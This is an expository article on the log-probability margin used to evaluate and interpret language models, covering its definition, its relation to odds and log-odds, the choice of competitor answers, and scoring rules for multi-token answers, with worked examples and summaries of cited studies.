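# The log-probability margin between a language model's expected answer and its strongest competitor

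## What does the margin measure?

The log-probability margin is the log-probability a language model gives the correct answer to a prompt minus the log-probability it gives the most probable wrong answer. A positive margin means that the correct answer ranks first, and a larger margin means that it is further ahead. Researchers mostly use the margin to measure the effect of altering something inside a model. Accuracy, the usual measure, only counts right and wrong answers, so it can stay the same even when a lot has changed inside the model.

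### From a prompt to a log-probability

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the last step multiplies the network's final internal state by a matrix with one vector per token, so a token's logit depends on how far that state points along the token's vector. A logit can be any real number, and it means little except in comparison with the logits of other tokens.

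The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates every logit, which makes them all positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to one. Write x for the prompt and z(v) for the logit of token v. Then

p(v | x) = exp(z(v)) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of this:

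log p(v | x) = z(v) − log Z(x)

The margin is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has one of −0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has one of −4.61. The probability of a long answer is a product of many small numbers, and *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), which extends a benchmark of healthcare questions, points out that such products can become numerically unstable. Logarithms help by turning the product into a sum.

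### Scoring a given answer

The margin depends on a method in which the tester supplies an answer and measures how probable the model makes it, rather than having the model write one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the steps. The tester appends the answer to the prompt and drops the answer's last token, because nothing after it needs predicting. One pass through the model then yields logits at every position. The tester applies the softmax and the logarithm at the positions that predict the answer's tokens, takes the log-probability of each token in the answer, and adds these up. This method scores each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the supplied answer, a procedure called teacher forcing.

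When the answer is a single token, the sum has only one term. Longer answers require decisions about how to handle length and wording, which a separate section below covers.

A tester can't tell from one score whether the model has the answer right, and so needs a candidate set, which is the list of answers to compare. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) gives the prompt "The bar closed" with the possible continuations "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", and describes the simplest selection rule in use, which is to take the candidate with the highest probability. The expected answer is the candidate that the test's makers designated as correct. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the expected answer scores highest.

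### The definition

The margin keeps the numbers that this rule throws away. For a prompt x,

m(x) = log p(expected | x) − max log p(c | x)

where the maximum runs over every candidate c other than the expected answer. The candidate that attains this maximum is the strongest competitor. It is tempting to call it the runner-up, but that is right only when the model is right. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, make the point about their own version of the measure: because the maximum leaves out the expected answer, the competitor is not in general the second-ranked token. When the model gets the prompt wrong, the strongest competitor is the candidate in first place.

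The margin m(x) is positive exactly when the expected answer ranks first, because an answer more probable than its strongest competitor is more probable than all the others. Accuracy over a set of prompts is therefore the proportion with a positive margin. A margin of zero is a tie, which this definition counts as a miss.

The size of m(x) has an equally direct reading. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so

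e^m(x) = p(expected | x) / p(strongest competitor | x)

and this is the odds of the expected answer against its strongest competitor. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, spells out the easy cases for two responses to the same prompt. At a margin of 0 they are equally probable, at log 2 (about 0.69) the preferred one is twice as probable, and at −log 2 it is half as probable. Every additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, wherever on the scale one starts.

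| Margin (nats) | Odds of the expected answer against its strongest competitor | Expected answer's share of the pair's combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The last column, 1/(1 + e^−m), is the expected answer's share of the probability that the model gives to two particular answers to one prompt. It is not the chance that the model is right. A badly trained model can favour the expected answer 99 to 1 on one prompt and the competitor 99 to 1 on the next. Fan and colleagues likewise describe their margin as a measure of conditional token preference, not of calibrated confidence, which would match how often the model is correct.

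If the expected answer has probability q, no competitor can have more than the remaining 1 − q, so the margin is at least log q − log(1 − q). An expected answer with more than half the probability therefore always has a positive margin. Below one half, the sign of the margin also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. An answer with probability 0.36 ranks first if the rest is spread thinly over many competitors, but second if one competitor has 0.40. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that can fill in tokens in any order, uses a mathematical model of whether the right token wins that assumes the worst case, in which a single competitor has all the remaining probability.

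### An invented example

Suppose that, after the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.50, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.05. We treat each of these three candidates as one token. The remaining 0.15 goes to tokens outside the candidate set, such as "a" or "located".

Canberra is the expected answer and Sydney its strongest competitor, so

m = ln 0.50 − ln 0.30 = ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51

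The margin is positive, and the model's answer is correct. The odds of Canberra against Sydney are e^0.51, or about 5 to 3. If Melbourne's probability doubled or fell to zero while Canberra's and Sydney's stayed the same, the margin would still be 0.51.

### Why logits are enough

For single-token answers one can skip the softmax altogether. Write a for the expected answer and b for its strongest competitor. Then

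m(x) = [z(a) − log Z(x)] − [z(b) − log Z(x)] = z(a) − z(b)

The normaliser sums over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for both tokens and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. The margin therefore equals the difference between the two logits. In the invented example the margin is 0.51, so if Canberra's logit were 14.00, Sydney's would have to be 13.49, whatever the logits of the other tokens.

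The cancellation saves little computation, but it matters because it leaves the margin unchanged when both answers' probabilities fall by the same factor. Suppose a change to the model sends most of the probability to unrelated tokens, so that Canberra falls from 0.50 to 0.05 and Sydney from 0.30 to 0.03. The right answer is now a tenth as likely as before, but the margin is still 0.51. Whether this is a strength or a weakness depends on the question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, count it as a strength. They switch off parts of a model, which can push probability onto tokens unrelated to either answer, and they argue that the logit gap is less noisy in such experiments than a difference of probabilities.

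In their experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to complete sentences such as "The capital of China is", then put a true but irrelevant sentence in front: "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." The margin was the logit of Beijing minus the logit of Tokyo. They kept only prompts the model completed correctly without the extra sentence and on which the extra sentence lowered the margin by at least 0.5. Across 19 kinds of relation, the margin fell by an average of 3.86, which divides the odds of the correct answer over its competitor by about 47. The selection inflates that average because it leaves out prompts on which the extra sentence had little or no effect, but one irrelevant sentence can clearly change the margin a lot.

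A model can have a large margin while giving the right answer only a moderate probability. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher 99.3 per cent of the time. Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. A margin of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1, so on a typical sentence the wrong name can have had a probability of only one or two per cent, and roughly half the probability must have gone to words that were neither name. The 49 per cent therefore does not mean that the model was half guessing between Mary and John.

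### Altering the model

Much of the interest in the margin comes from experiments that change a model and then measure the margin again. Such a change, called an intervention, can be made to the model's weights or to its internal activations (the numbers its components compute while processing a prompt). An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) warn in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering too weakly fails to produce the intended behaviour, while steering too strongly damages the model's performance beyond repair.

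Return to the invented model and suppose that someone ablates one of its components. Canberra's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.36 and Sydney's rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The new margin is

m = ln(0.36/0.34) = 0.06

The model still answers correctly, but the odds of Canberra against Sydney have fallen from 5:3 to almost even. The margin has fallen by 0.45, of which 0.33 comes from Canberra's loss and 0.12 from Sydney's gain. If the experimenter had recorded only whether the model answered correctly, this component would have looked irrelevant to the question.

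The margin can also change without changing the model's answer. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) ranks small parts of medical language models by how much altering each one lowers the margin. The paper warns that this score can differ from zero even when no prediction changes, and it measures the effects on accuracy separately.

### Where the measure comes from

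The margin has at least three ancestors, and they arose for different purposes.

The oldest is in machine learning, in classification, where a program must give each item one of several labels. With two labels, a margin records which side of the dividing line an item falls on and how far it is from the line. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, started from a generalised margin that works for more than two labels. Earlier methods had mostly split such a problem into many separate yes-or-no problems, but the generalised margin let Crammer and Singer train a single classifier directly. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) states the multiclass margin in its modern form: the score of the true label minus the score of the highest-scoring other label. m(x) is the same quantity with answers in place of labels and log-probabilities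 in place of scores. Crammer and Singer used the margin to train a classifier, whereas the experiments above use it to measure an existing model.

Linguists have used this comparison to study grammar. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested recurrent neural networks on sentences that begin like "The keys to the cabinet". The verb should be "are", to agree with "keys", but the nearer noun is singular and would take "is". A network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural erred on fewer than one per cent of sentences. A network trained only as a language model did worse than chance on the harder ones. The margin between the correct and incorrect verb forms was therefore negative on more than half of those sentences, which suggests that the intervening noun biased the network towards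 the wrong form rather than making it guess at random.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with pioneering the minimal-pair test, in which two sequences differ in a single token and only one is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sequence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (2019) is a large benchmark of such pairs for English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. These tests mostly use only the sign of the margin. For example, *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) divides the probability of "are" by the combined probability of "are" and "is", and counts the model as correct when the result exceeds one half. That fraction is the last column of the table above, and it exceeds one half exactly when the margin is positive.

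The third line of work comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Wang and colleagues called their measure the logit difference. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured how much the gap between the two names changed. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in the text, and a large drop indicated that the head had been contributing to the right answer. The size of the margin matters here because the effect of a single head may be far too small to change the answer.

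*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) combines the second and third lines of work. It subtracts the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one, both before and after an ablation.

### One quantity, many names

The margin has no standard name. Wang and colleagues call it the "logit difference", Shreyas and colleagues the "decision margin", and Zheng and Shi a gold-over-distractor margin, where "gold" is the field's word for the correct answer. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which studies models that pick from long lists of options, uses "gold margin". *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which studies answers that a model encodes internally but fails to produce, uses "selection margin". "Expected-versus-competitor margin" would also work as a description, but it isn't an established term.

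The rival answer varies from paper to paper, and the names given to the margin hide this. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) tests how models take in new facts through a form of retraining that uses little memory. Its "gold-vs-distractor" margin compares the correct answer with one wrong answer drawn at random from similar questions, and it averages the log-probability over tokens, where other papers sum it. A positive margin shows that the correct answer scored higher than that one wrong answer, but another wrong answer may have scored higher than both.

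## Which rival should the expected answer be compared with?

Papers that report a margin choose the rival in several ways, and the choice can change the result a lot. In the invented example, Canberra has a probability of 0.50, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.15. Canberra's lead ranges from 0 to 2.30, depending on the rival. In the table, a is the expected answer, r is a rival the experimenter picks, c is any other candidate, and p(a) is short for p(a | x).

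| Rival | Formula | Canberra's value | A use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named rival (here Melbourne) | log p(a) − log p(r) | 2.30 | Studying one particular confusion |
| A rival drawn from similar questions | log p(a) − log p(r), with r random | Varies with the draw | Testing for knowledge without a list of options |
| The average of the other candidates | log p(a) − mean log p(c) | 1.41 | Comparing two groups of words |
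| The strongest in a closed list | log p(a) − max log p(c) | 0.51 | Multiple-choice questions |
| The strongest in the vocabulary | The same, with c any other token | 0.51 | Free-text answers |
| All others combined | log p(a) − log Σ p(c) | 0.36 (0 against the whole vocabulary) | Measuring how far an answer is suppressed, whatever replaces it |
| The model's top two answers | log p(first) − log p(second) | 0.51 | Prompts with no known answer |

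Adding rivals to the candidate set can only lower the margin or leave it unchanged, because the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The lead over one named rival is therefore at least as large as the margin in any list that contains that rival. For single-token answers, the margin in a list is at least as large as the margin over the whole vocabulary, so a short list of weak rivals can make a model look better than it is.

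### One rival, picked or drawn at random

A named rival suits a question about one particular mistake. Zheng and Shi wanted to know whether a sentence about Tokyo would make a model less inclined to answer "Beijing", so Tokyo had to be the rival. *Mechanist* (2026), a paper on using AI to discover how models work, likewise compares the summed log-probability of a correct completion with that of a single wrong one. To get the change in accuracy after an intervention, it counts the items that went from wrong to right, subtracts those that went from right to wrong, and divides by the total number of items.

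When a question has no obvious rival answer, one can be sampled at random, but a random wrong answer is much easier to beat than the best wrong answer. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* uses questions about streets, shops and landmarks in small cities, and for each one it samples five wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions. It matches them by relation and answer type where possible, so that a question about the nearest road gets other roads as rivals. Before any retraining, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored the correct answer above a sampled one in 71 per cent of pairs, and the average margin was 3.87 nats per token. But when the model had to write the answer itself, it got only 8 per cent exactly right. Formatting may explain part of the difference, since an exact-match test rejects a right answer in the wrong form.

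The random rival was good enough for the paper's purpose, which was to measure how much the model had already learned. When codes such as "C-TRAIN-001" replaced the real names, the average lead fell from 3.87 to 0.26 and the preference rate fell to 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The comparison works because both versions of the test choose rivals the same way. But the 3.87 lead alone is weak evidence of whether the model would answer correctly.

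### The average rival and the strongest one

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, subtracts the mean logit of the other candidates from the logit of the correct count. The answers are nearly always 1, 2 or 3, so the mean is over two logits. This measure is a linear function of the model's internal state, which makes it convenient for calculating how much each component contributes. However, its sign no longer shows whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose the correct count has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have logits of 6 and 0. The measure is then 2, even though the correct count is 1 below its strongest competitor.

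An average is easier to defend when the experiment has no single expected answer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the average score of a set of words for living things with that of a set for lifeless ones. The researchers worried that many irrelevant, low-scoring words might dilute the average, so they also tried averaging only the highest-scoring words in each set. They kept the full average because it included every word in both sets and was stable across models.

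For a multiple-choice question, the natural rival is the strongest other option in the list, since the margin over it is positive exactly when the test counts the model as correct. However, the model may give something outside the list a higher probability than any listed option, such as "located" in the Canberra example, and this margin would not show it.

Taking the maximum over the whole vocabulary removes this weakness. Fan and colleagues do so at every position of the correct answer, given the correct tokens up to that point:

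m_t = z(y_t) − max z(v), over every token v other than y_t

Here y_t is the correct token at position t. They used this margin to compare ordinary Qwen3 models with Continuum-LM, a modified version that runs each layer's computation four times instead of once. The tasks included predicting the products of chemical reactions, where nobody could list all the plausible wrong answers in advance. Continuum-LM had the higher mean margin on all eight tasks at both model sizes, although at the smaller size the two distributions overlapped heavily on most tasks. Exact-match accuracy also rose on all eight, from an average of 10 to 18 per cent at the smaller size. The two measures can differ because the margin is calculated with every earlier token correct, while a model writing freely continues from any mistakes it has made.

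Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, study mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks. They predict how swapping one subnetwork changes the model's preference between answers. They choose as the rival the highest-scoring wrong token among the question's option tokens and other tokens that the unaltered model scored highly. They then keep that rival fixed, because switching partway would make the measure less smooth.

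### A rewording is not a rival

A vocabulary contains many ways to write the same answer, and the strongest competitor may be one of them. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully in one word, without using a forbidden word. When the forbidden word was not the answer, the model usually ranked the right answer first and sometimes ranked variants of it just below. In one example, the top four tokens were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". When the researchers forbade "Football", they could reliably expect the model to answer "Tennis". The instruction had suppressed the variants too, so the relevant competitor was "Tennis".

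Treating another spelling of the expected answer as a rival can distort the margin. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Football", 0.20 to "Futbol" and 0.02 to "Tennis". The margin is ln 3, or 1.10, over "Futbol" and ln 30, or 3.40, over "Tennis". If an intervention only shifts probability from one spelling to the other, so that "Football" falls to 0.38 and "Futbol" rises to 0.42, the margin over the strongest competitor in the whole vocabulary drops to −0.10. The test then records an error, even though the model still gives football the most probability of any sport. The margin over "Tennis" remains positive, at 2.94.

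The experimenter therefore has to decide which strings count as the same answer before looking for the strongest competitor. One can then remove the variants from the candidate set or add their probabilities. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, adds the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes". A different answer that is also correct is harder to handle. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on one reference answer can miss valid alternatives.

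### All rivals combined

Instead of picking a rival, one can set the expected answer against everything else. The result is the log-odds:

L(x) = log p(a) − log Σ p(c)

where the sum runs over every candidate c other than a. If the candidate set is the whole vocabulary, the sum is 1 − p(a), and L becomes the familiar log of p/(1 − p).

The log-odds and the margin are closely related. Suppose there are K candidates and b is the strongest competitor. The sum has K − 1 terms and p(b) is one of them, so the sum is at least p(b). No term is larger than p(b), so the sum is at most (K − 1) p(b). Taking logarithms and subtracting from log p(a) gives

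m − ln(K − 1) ≤ L ≤ m

With two candidates, ln(K − 1) is zero and the two measures are equal. With more candidates, L is near the top of the range when one competitor has almost all the rivals' probability, and at the bottom when all the rivals are equally probable.

In the Canberra example, K is 3, so L must lie between 0.51 − ln 2 = −0.18 and 0.51. Sydney and Melbourne have a combined probability of 0.35, so L is ln(0.50/0.35) = 0.36, which is inside the range.

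The log-odds is positive only if the expected answer has more than half of the candidates' combined probability, whereas a positive margin requires only that it rank first. On a question with four options, a margin above ln 3, or 1.10, also guarantees a majority. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same guarantee requires a margin of 10.8, so it is of little use there. The margin and the log-odds can differ widely. In GPT-2 small, the average margin between the two names was 3.56, but the right name's average probability of 49 per cent corresponds to a log-odds of −0.04.

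The log-odds also responds to rivals that the margin ignores. If Melbourne's probability doubles to 0.10 and nothing else in the list changes, the log-odds falls from 0.36 to 0.22. This suits a study like *Forbidden Facts*, which measured how strongly the instruction suppressed the right answer, whatever replaced it. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, among prompts the researchers selected for a strong effect. Over a whole vocabulary, however, the log-odds also counts rewordings of the answer as rivals, so the researchers accepted any upper- or lower-case version of it.

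### Why a log-ratio

It would be simpler to report how much the probability of the expected answer changes, or how much its log-probability does. An appendix to *Forbidden Facts* explains what goes wrong with each. All the changes in this table move the probability by about one percentage point:

| Change in the answer's probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
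| 50% to 51% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 99% to 99.9999% | 0.01 | 9.22 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −9.21 | −9.22 |

By probability alone, these changes are almost the same size. The log-probability separates the last row from the others but not the second, because it flattens out as the probability approaches one. Only the log-odds treats the second and third rows as mirror images. (The appendix's own mirror example ends at 0.00001%, which is one zero too many.)

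The appendix also proves that raising an answer's logit by c, with all other logits unchanged, raises its log-odds by exactly c. The odds of a are exp(z(a)) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)) over all other tokens u, so adding c to z(a) multiplies the numerator by e^c and leaves the denominator unchanged. The margin also rises by c, since it equals z(a) − z(b). If the other logits stay fixed, going from 99% to 99.9999% therefore requires raising the answer's logit by 9.22, but the probability rises by only about 0.01, which hides the size of the change.

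Nobody using the model would notice the difference between 99% and 99.9999%, so a change in probability may be the better measure of how the model behaves. But Wang and colleagues were studying the model's internals, where a large change in logits means a large change in activations.

Real data often lie at these extremes. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59 per cent of examples, so the probability could not fall much further, but log-ratios could still move. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tampers with a model's written reasoning and measures the effect on its answer. Once the answer flips, the change in probability stays near its maximum of 1, but the change in log-probability still distinguishes one kind of tampering from another. A plain log-probability is enough here because the probability being measured has fallen towards zero. It would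 not have helped with answers that were becoming more certain.

### The gap between the top two answers

The last variant needs no correct answer. Subtract the log-probability of the model's second choice from that of its first:

g(x) = log p(first) − log p(second)

When the model is right, g equals m. When it is wrong, g is at most −m, with equality only if the expected answer is in second place. If Canberra and Sydney swapped probabilities, m would change from 0.51 to −0.51, but g would stay at 0.51. The gap therefore measures how far the model's top answer leads the second, whether or not the top answer is correct.

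Choices made by a wide margin might still be right more often than those made by a narrow one. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that rank candidates, most of them not language models. In one test, on the SciFact dataset, the search model ColBERTv2 scored 5,183 research abstracts against each of 300 scientific claims. The researchers then measured how well different signals picked out the claims for which the top abstract was relevant. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The top abstract's score reached 0.764, and the gap between the top two scores reached 0.836. Some claims produce high scores for every abstract, and subtracting one score from another cancels this shared part, just as the normaliser cancels in the margin.

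The top two abstracts were distinct alternatives. They shared 7.3 per cent of their content words, against 3.0 per cent for two abstracts picked at random, and no claim had near-duplicates in the top two places. When the researchers instead drew ten answers per case from a language model with 7 billion parameters, the two highest-scoring samples were identical in 87.7 per cent of cases, so there was usually no rival answer to compare. Over 600 cases, the gap between those two samples had an AUROC of 0.409, with a confidence interval from 0.378 to 0.524, and so carried no usable signal. The model's probabilities were still informative, since the log-probability divided by the answer's length reached 0.872 on the same cases, though some of that figure arose because longer answers happened to be right more often. Jiang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the list before taking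 the gap.

Their experiments also bear on whether to subtract the strongest rival's score or an average. They built a system that ranks 8,553 diseases for a patient. For each choice of what to subtract from the top disease's score, they measured accuracy on the 10 per cent of ultra-rare cases where the result was highest. Subtracting the second-ranked disease's score gave an accuracy of 81.0 per cent. Subtracting the tenth gave 74.1 per cent, the hundredth 62.3 per cent, and the mean of the whole list 47.9 per cent, hardly better than the 45.8 per cent from subtracting nothing. The absolute figures are uncertain because the patient records and disease profiles partly share sources. But the steady decline suggests that most of the information is in the closest rivals, and that averaging over a long list obscures it.

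The scale also affects how the gap between the top two compares with the top score. LIRICAL, a diagnostic tool, reports the same ranking both as likelihood ratios and as probabilities. With likelihood ratios, the gap's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's. With probabilities, it was 0.281 lower, because the top probability was at the upper end of its range in 79.8 per cent of cases and the top two were numerically equal in 28.0 per cent.

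No gap between candidates is a good measure of whether the list contains a right answer. When Jiang and colleagues removed some of SciFact's abstracts at random, so that some claims had no relevant abstract left, the gap between the top two scores was worse at detecting those claims than the top score alone. Subtracting the scores cancelled their overall level, which falls when nothing in the list fits. A margin in a closed list has the same limitation. Reporting the candidates' combined probability next to the margin would show how much of the model's probability the list covers.

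## How are answers of several tokens or several wordings scored?

Every answer in the examples so far has been a single token. Most answers are longer, and many have several wordings, so the tester has to decide how to combine several log-probabilities into one score. That decision can change the sign of the margin, and so whether the model counts as right.

### Adding up the tokens

Take the prompt "The capital of Malaysia is", with "Kuala Lumpur" as the expected answer and "Singapore" as its competitor. We treat the first as two tokens and the second as one. One run of the model gives two numbers for "Kuala Lumpur": the log-probability of "Kuala" after the prompt, and that of "Lumpur" after the prompt and "Kuala". A second run scores "Singapore". The simplest score is the sum described earlier:

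S(a | x) = Σ log p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

where a_t is token number t of the answer a. The sum is the log-probability of the whole string, so the difference between two sums is still the log of the odds of one string against the other.

However, the shortcut of subtracting raw logits no longer works, because the normaliser for each token depends on all the text before that token. Two candidates have the same normalisers up to and including the first token where they differ. After that, their normalisers differ and don't cancel.

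Suppose a model gives "Kuala" a probability of 0.30, "Lumpur" after it 0.99, and "Singapore" 0.44. The string "Kuala Lumpur" then has a probability of 0.297. Summing the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens gives a margin of ln(0.297/0.44) = −0.39, so by this score the model gets the question wrong.

Summing the tokens' log-probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.11. This is appropriate for measuring how likely the model is to produce exactly that string, but it makes it harder to tell which of several options the model prefers, since an option's length usually has nothing to do with whether it is right.

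### Averages and corrections

Three other rules adjust the sum. In these rules, n(a) is the number of tokens in the answer a, c(a) is its number of characters or bytes, and x₀ is a neutral prompt that leaves out the question.

Mean per token: S(a | x) / n(a)

Mean per character or byte: S(a | x) / c(a)

Corrected for the answer's general likelihood: S(a | x) − S(a | x₀)

The last rule comes from *Surface Form Competition*, which states it as a ratio of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. For the prompt "The man broke his toe because", the neutral prompt is just "because". For the Malaysian example, we can use "The capital is" as the neutral prompt. Suppose that "Kuala Lumpur" has a probability of 0.003 after this prompt and "Singapore" has 0.011.

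| Rule | Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.21 | −0.82 | −0.39 |
| Mean per token | −0.61 | −0.82 | 0.21 |
| Mean per character | −0.101 | −0.091 | −0.010 |
| Corrected | 4.60 | 3.69 | 0.91 |

The model is the same in every row, but it is right under two rules and wrong under the other two.

The mean per token favours long answers with predictable parts. "Kuala" alone scores −1.20, and adding "Lumpur", which is almost certain after "Kuala", improves the average to −0.61. The mean also depends on how the model's tokeniser splits the text. Averaging per character or per byte avoids this dependence, so it suits comparisons between models with different tokenisers. Averaging per byte has a smaller problem across scripts, because the usual encoding stores a plain Latin letter in one byte and most Chinese characters in three. With any of these averages, e^m is no longer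 the odds of one answer against the other, and a margin in nats per token can't be compared with one in nats.

The corrected score measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. In the example, the question makes "Kuala Lumpur" 99 times as likely and "Singapore" 40 times as likely. The score therefore favours answers that would be unlikely without the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an answer that suits many different questions gets an artificially low score.

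No rule is best everywhere. *Surface Form Competition* compared them on 16 multiple-choice test sets, using OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in several sizes. The largest GPT-3 did best with a different rule on each of these three:

| Test set | Sum | Mean per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
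| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

The paper suggests reasons for the first two. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which have a high probability as they stand. HellaSwag's wrong options are machine-written text that is on topic but slightly odd, so how naturally an option reads matters more than how well it fits the question. Across all the test sets, the correction came first or tied for first in 62 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on model size.

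The paper also suggests why averaging works. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly indicates how improbable the answer is in general. Dividing by length would then partly correct for that improbability.

On these three test sets, the choice of scoring rule changes accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Experimenters who report margins for long answers should therefore choose the rule in advance, state which one they used, and check whether the margin has the same sign under a second rule.

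### When wordings compete

The correction addresses a problem with wording. *Surface Form Competition* gives the example question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it may go to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which could then lose to "Puddle" even if the model strongly favours some kind of bath. The paper calls this surface form competition.

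To test whether this competition caused the errors, the paper reversed the questions in one test set. The original questions scored each option, such as "he dropped a hammer on his foot", as the reason for "the man broke his toe". The reversed questions put each option first and scored "the man broke his toe" after it. Because the scored string is always the same, rewordings can't favour one option over another, and the sum, the mean and the correction all pick the same answer. The paper reports that this did slightly better on average than the correction had on the original questions, but its table shows the opposite. Averaged over the eight model sizes, accuracy was 71.9 per cent with the sum on the original questions, 74.8 per cent with the correction, and 72.7 per cent on the reversed questions. Removing the competition recovered only about a quarter of the correction's gain. The reversed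 sentences may have been harder, because "so" and "because" aren't perfect opposites, but the test is weak evidence that competition explains most of the gain.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the effect of competition between wordings without listing every rewording of an answer. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers. If the total is M, all unlisted strings together have probability 1 − M, so the unlisted rewordings of any answer can have at most that much. Even if every unlisted string were a rewording of the second-placed answer, that answer could match or overtake the first only if 1 − M were at least as large as the gap between their probabilities.

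In the Canberra example, the listed answers have a total probability of 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is less than the 0.20 gap between Canberra and Sydney, so the margin stays positive even if all of it belongs to other wordings of Sydney. The margin was 0.51 for the listed answers, but counting other wordings could put it anywhere from ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11, if the whole 0.15 belongs to Sydney, to ln(0.65/0.30) = 0.77, if it all belongs to Canberra.

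### Does more probability on the listed answers help?

If unlisted rewordings cause errors, moving probability from them to the listed answers should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Two GPT-3 models, curie and davinci, and Meta's OPT 30B had only learned to predict text. The other three, including Google's FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had been trained further, for example to follow instructions. Each prompt contained zero to eight worked examples and the question, which appeared alone, with the options in a sentence, or with lettered options.

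Showing the options moved the probability as intended. With two worked examples and no options in the prompt, the bound ruled out any effect of competition for at most 5 per cent of davinci's answers, compared with at least 94 per cent when the prompt included lettered options.

Higher probability on the listed answers did not always go with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 1.00 on all three test sets for FLAN-T5 and at least 0.86 for text-davinci-003. For OPT 30B it was negative on all three, reaching −0.91, and curie's results were similar. Those two models were most accurate when given only the question, even though they then put hardly any probability on the listed answers. FLAN-T5's result deserves some caution because its training data included two of the three test sets.

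Another of their experiments suggests why the two measures diverge. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they gave models the options without the question. This raised the average probability on the listed answers from zero to 67 per cent. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 more points but raised accuracy by about 12. The model could learn from the options which strings were eligible, and the question moved probability among them. The margin responds only to the second effect, since a factor common to all the listed answers cancels.

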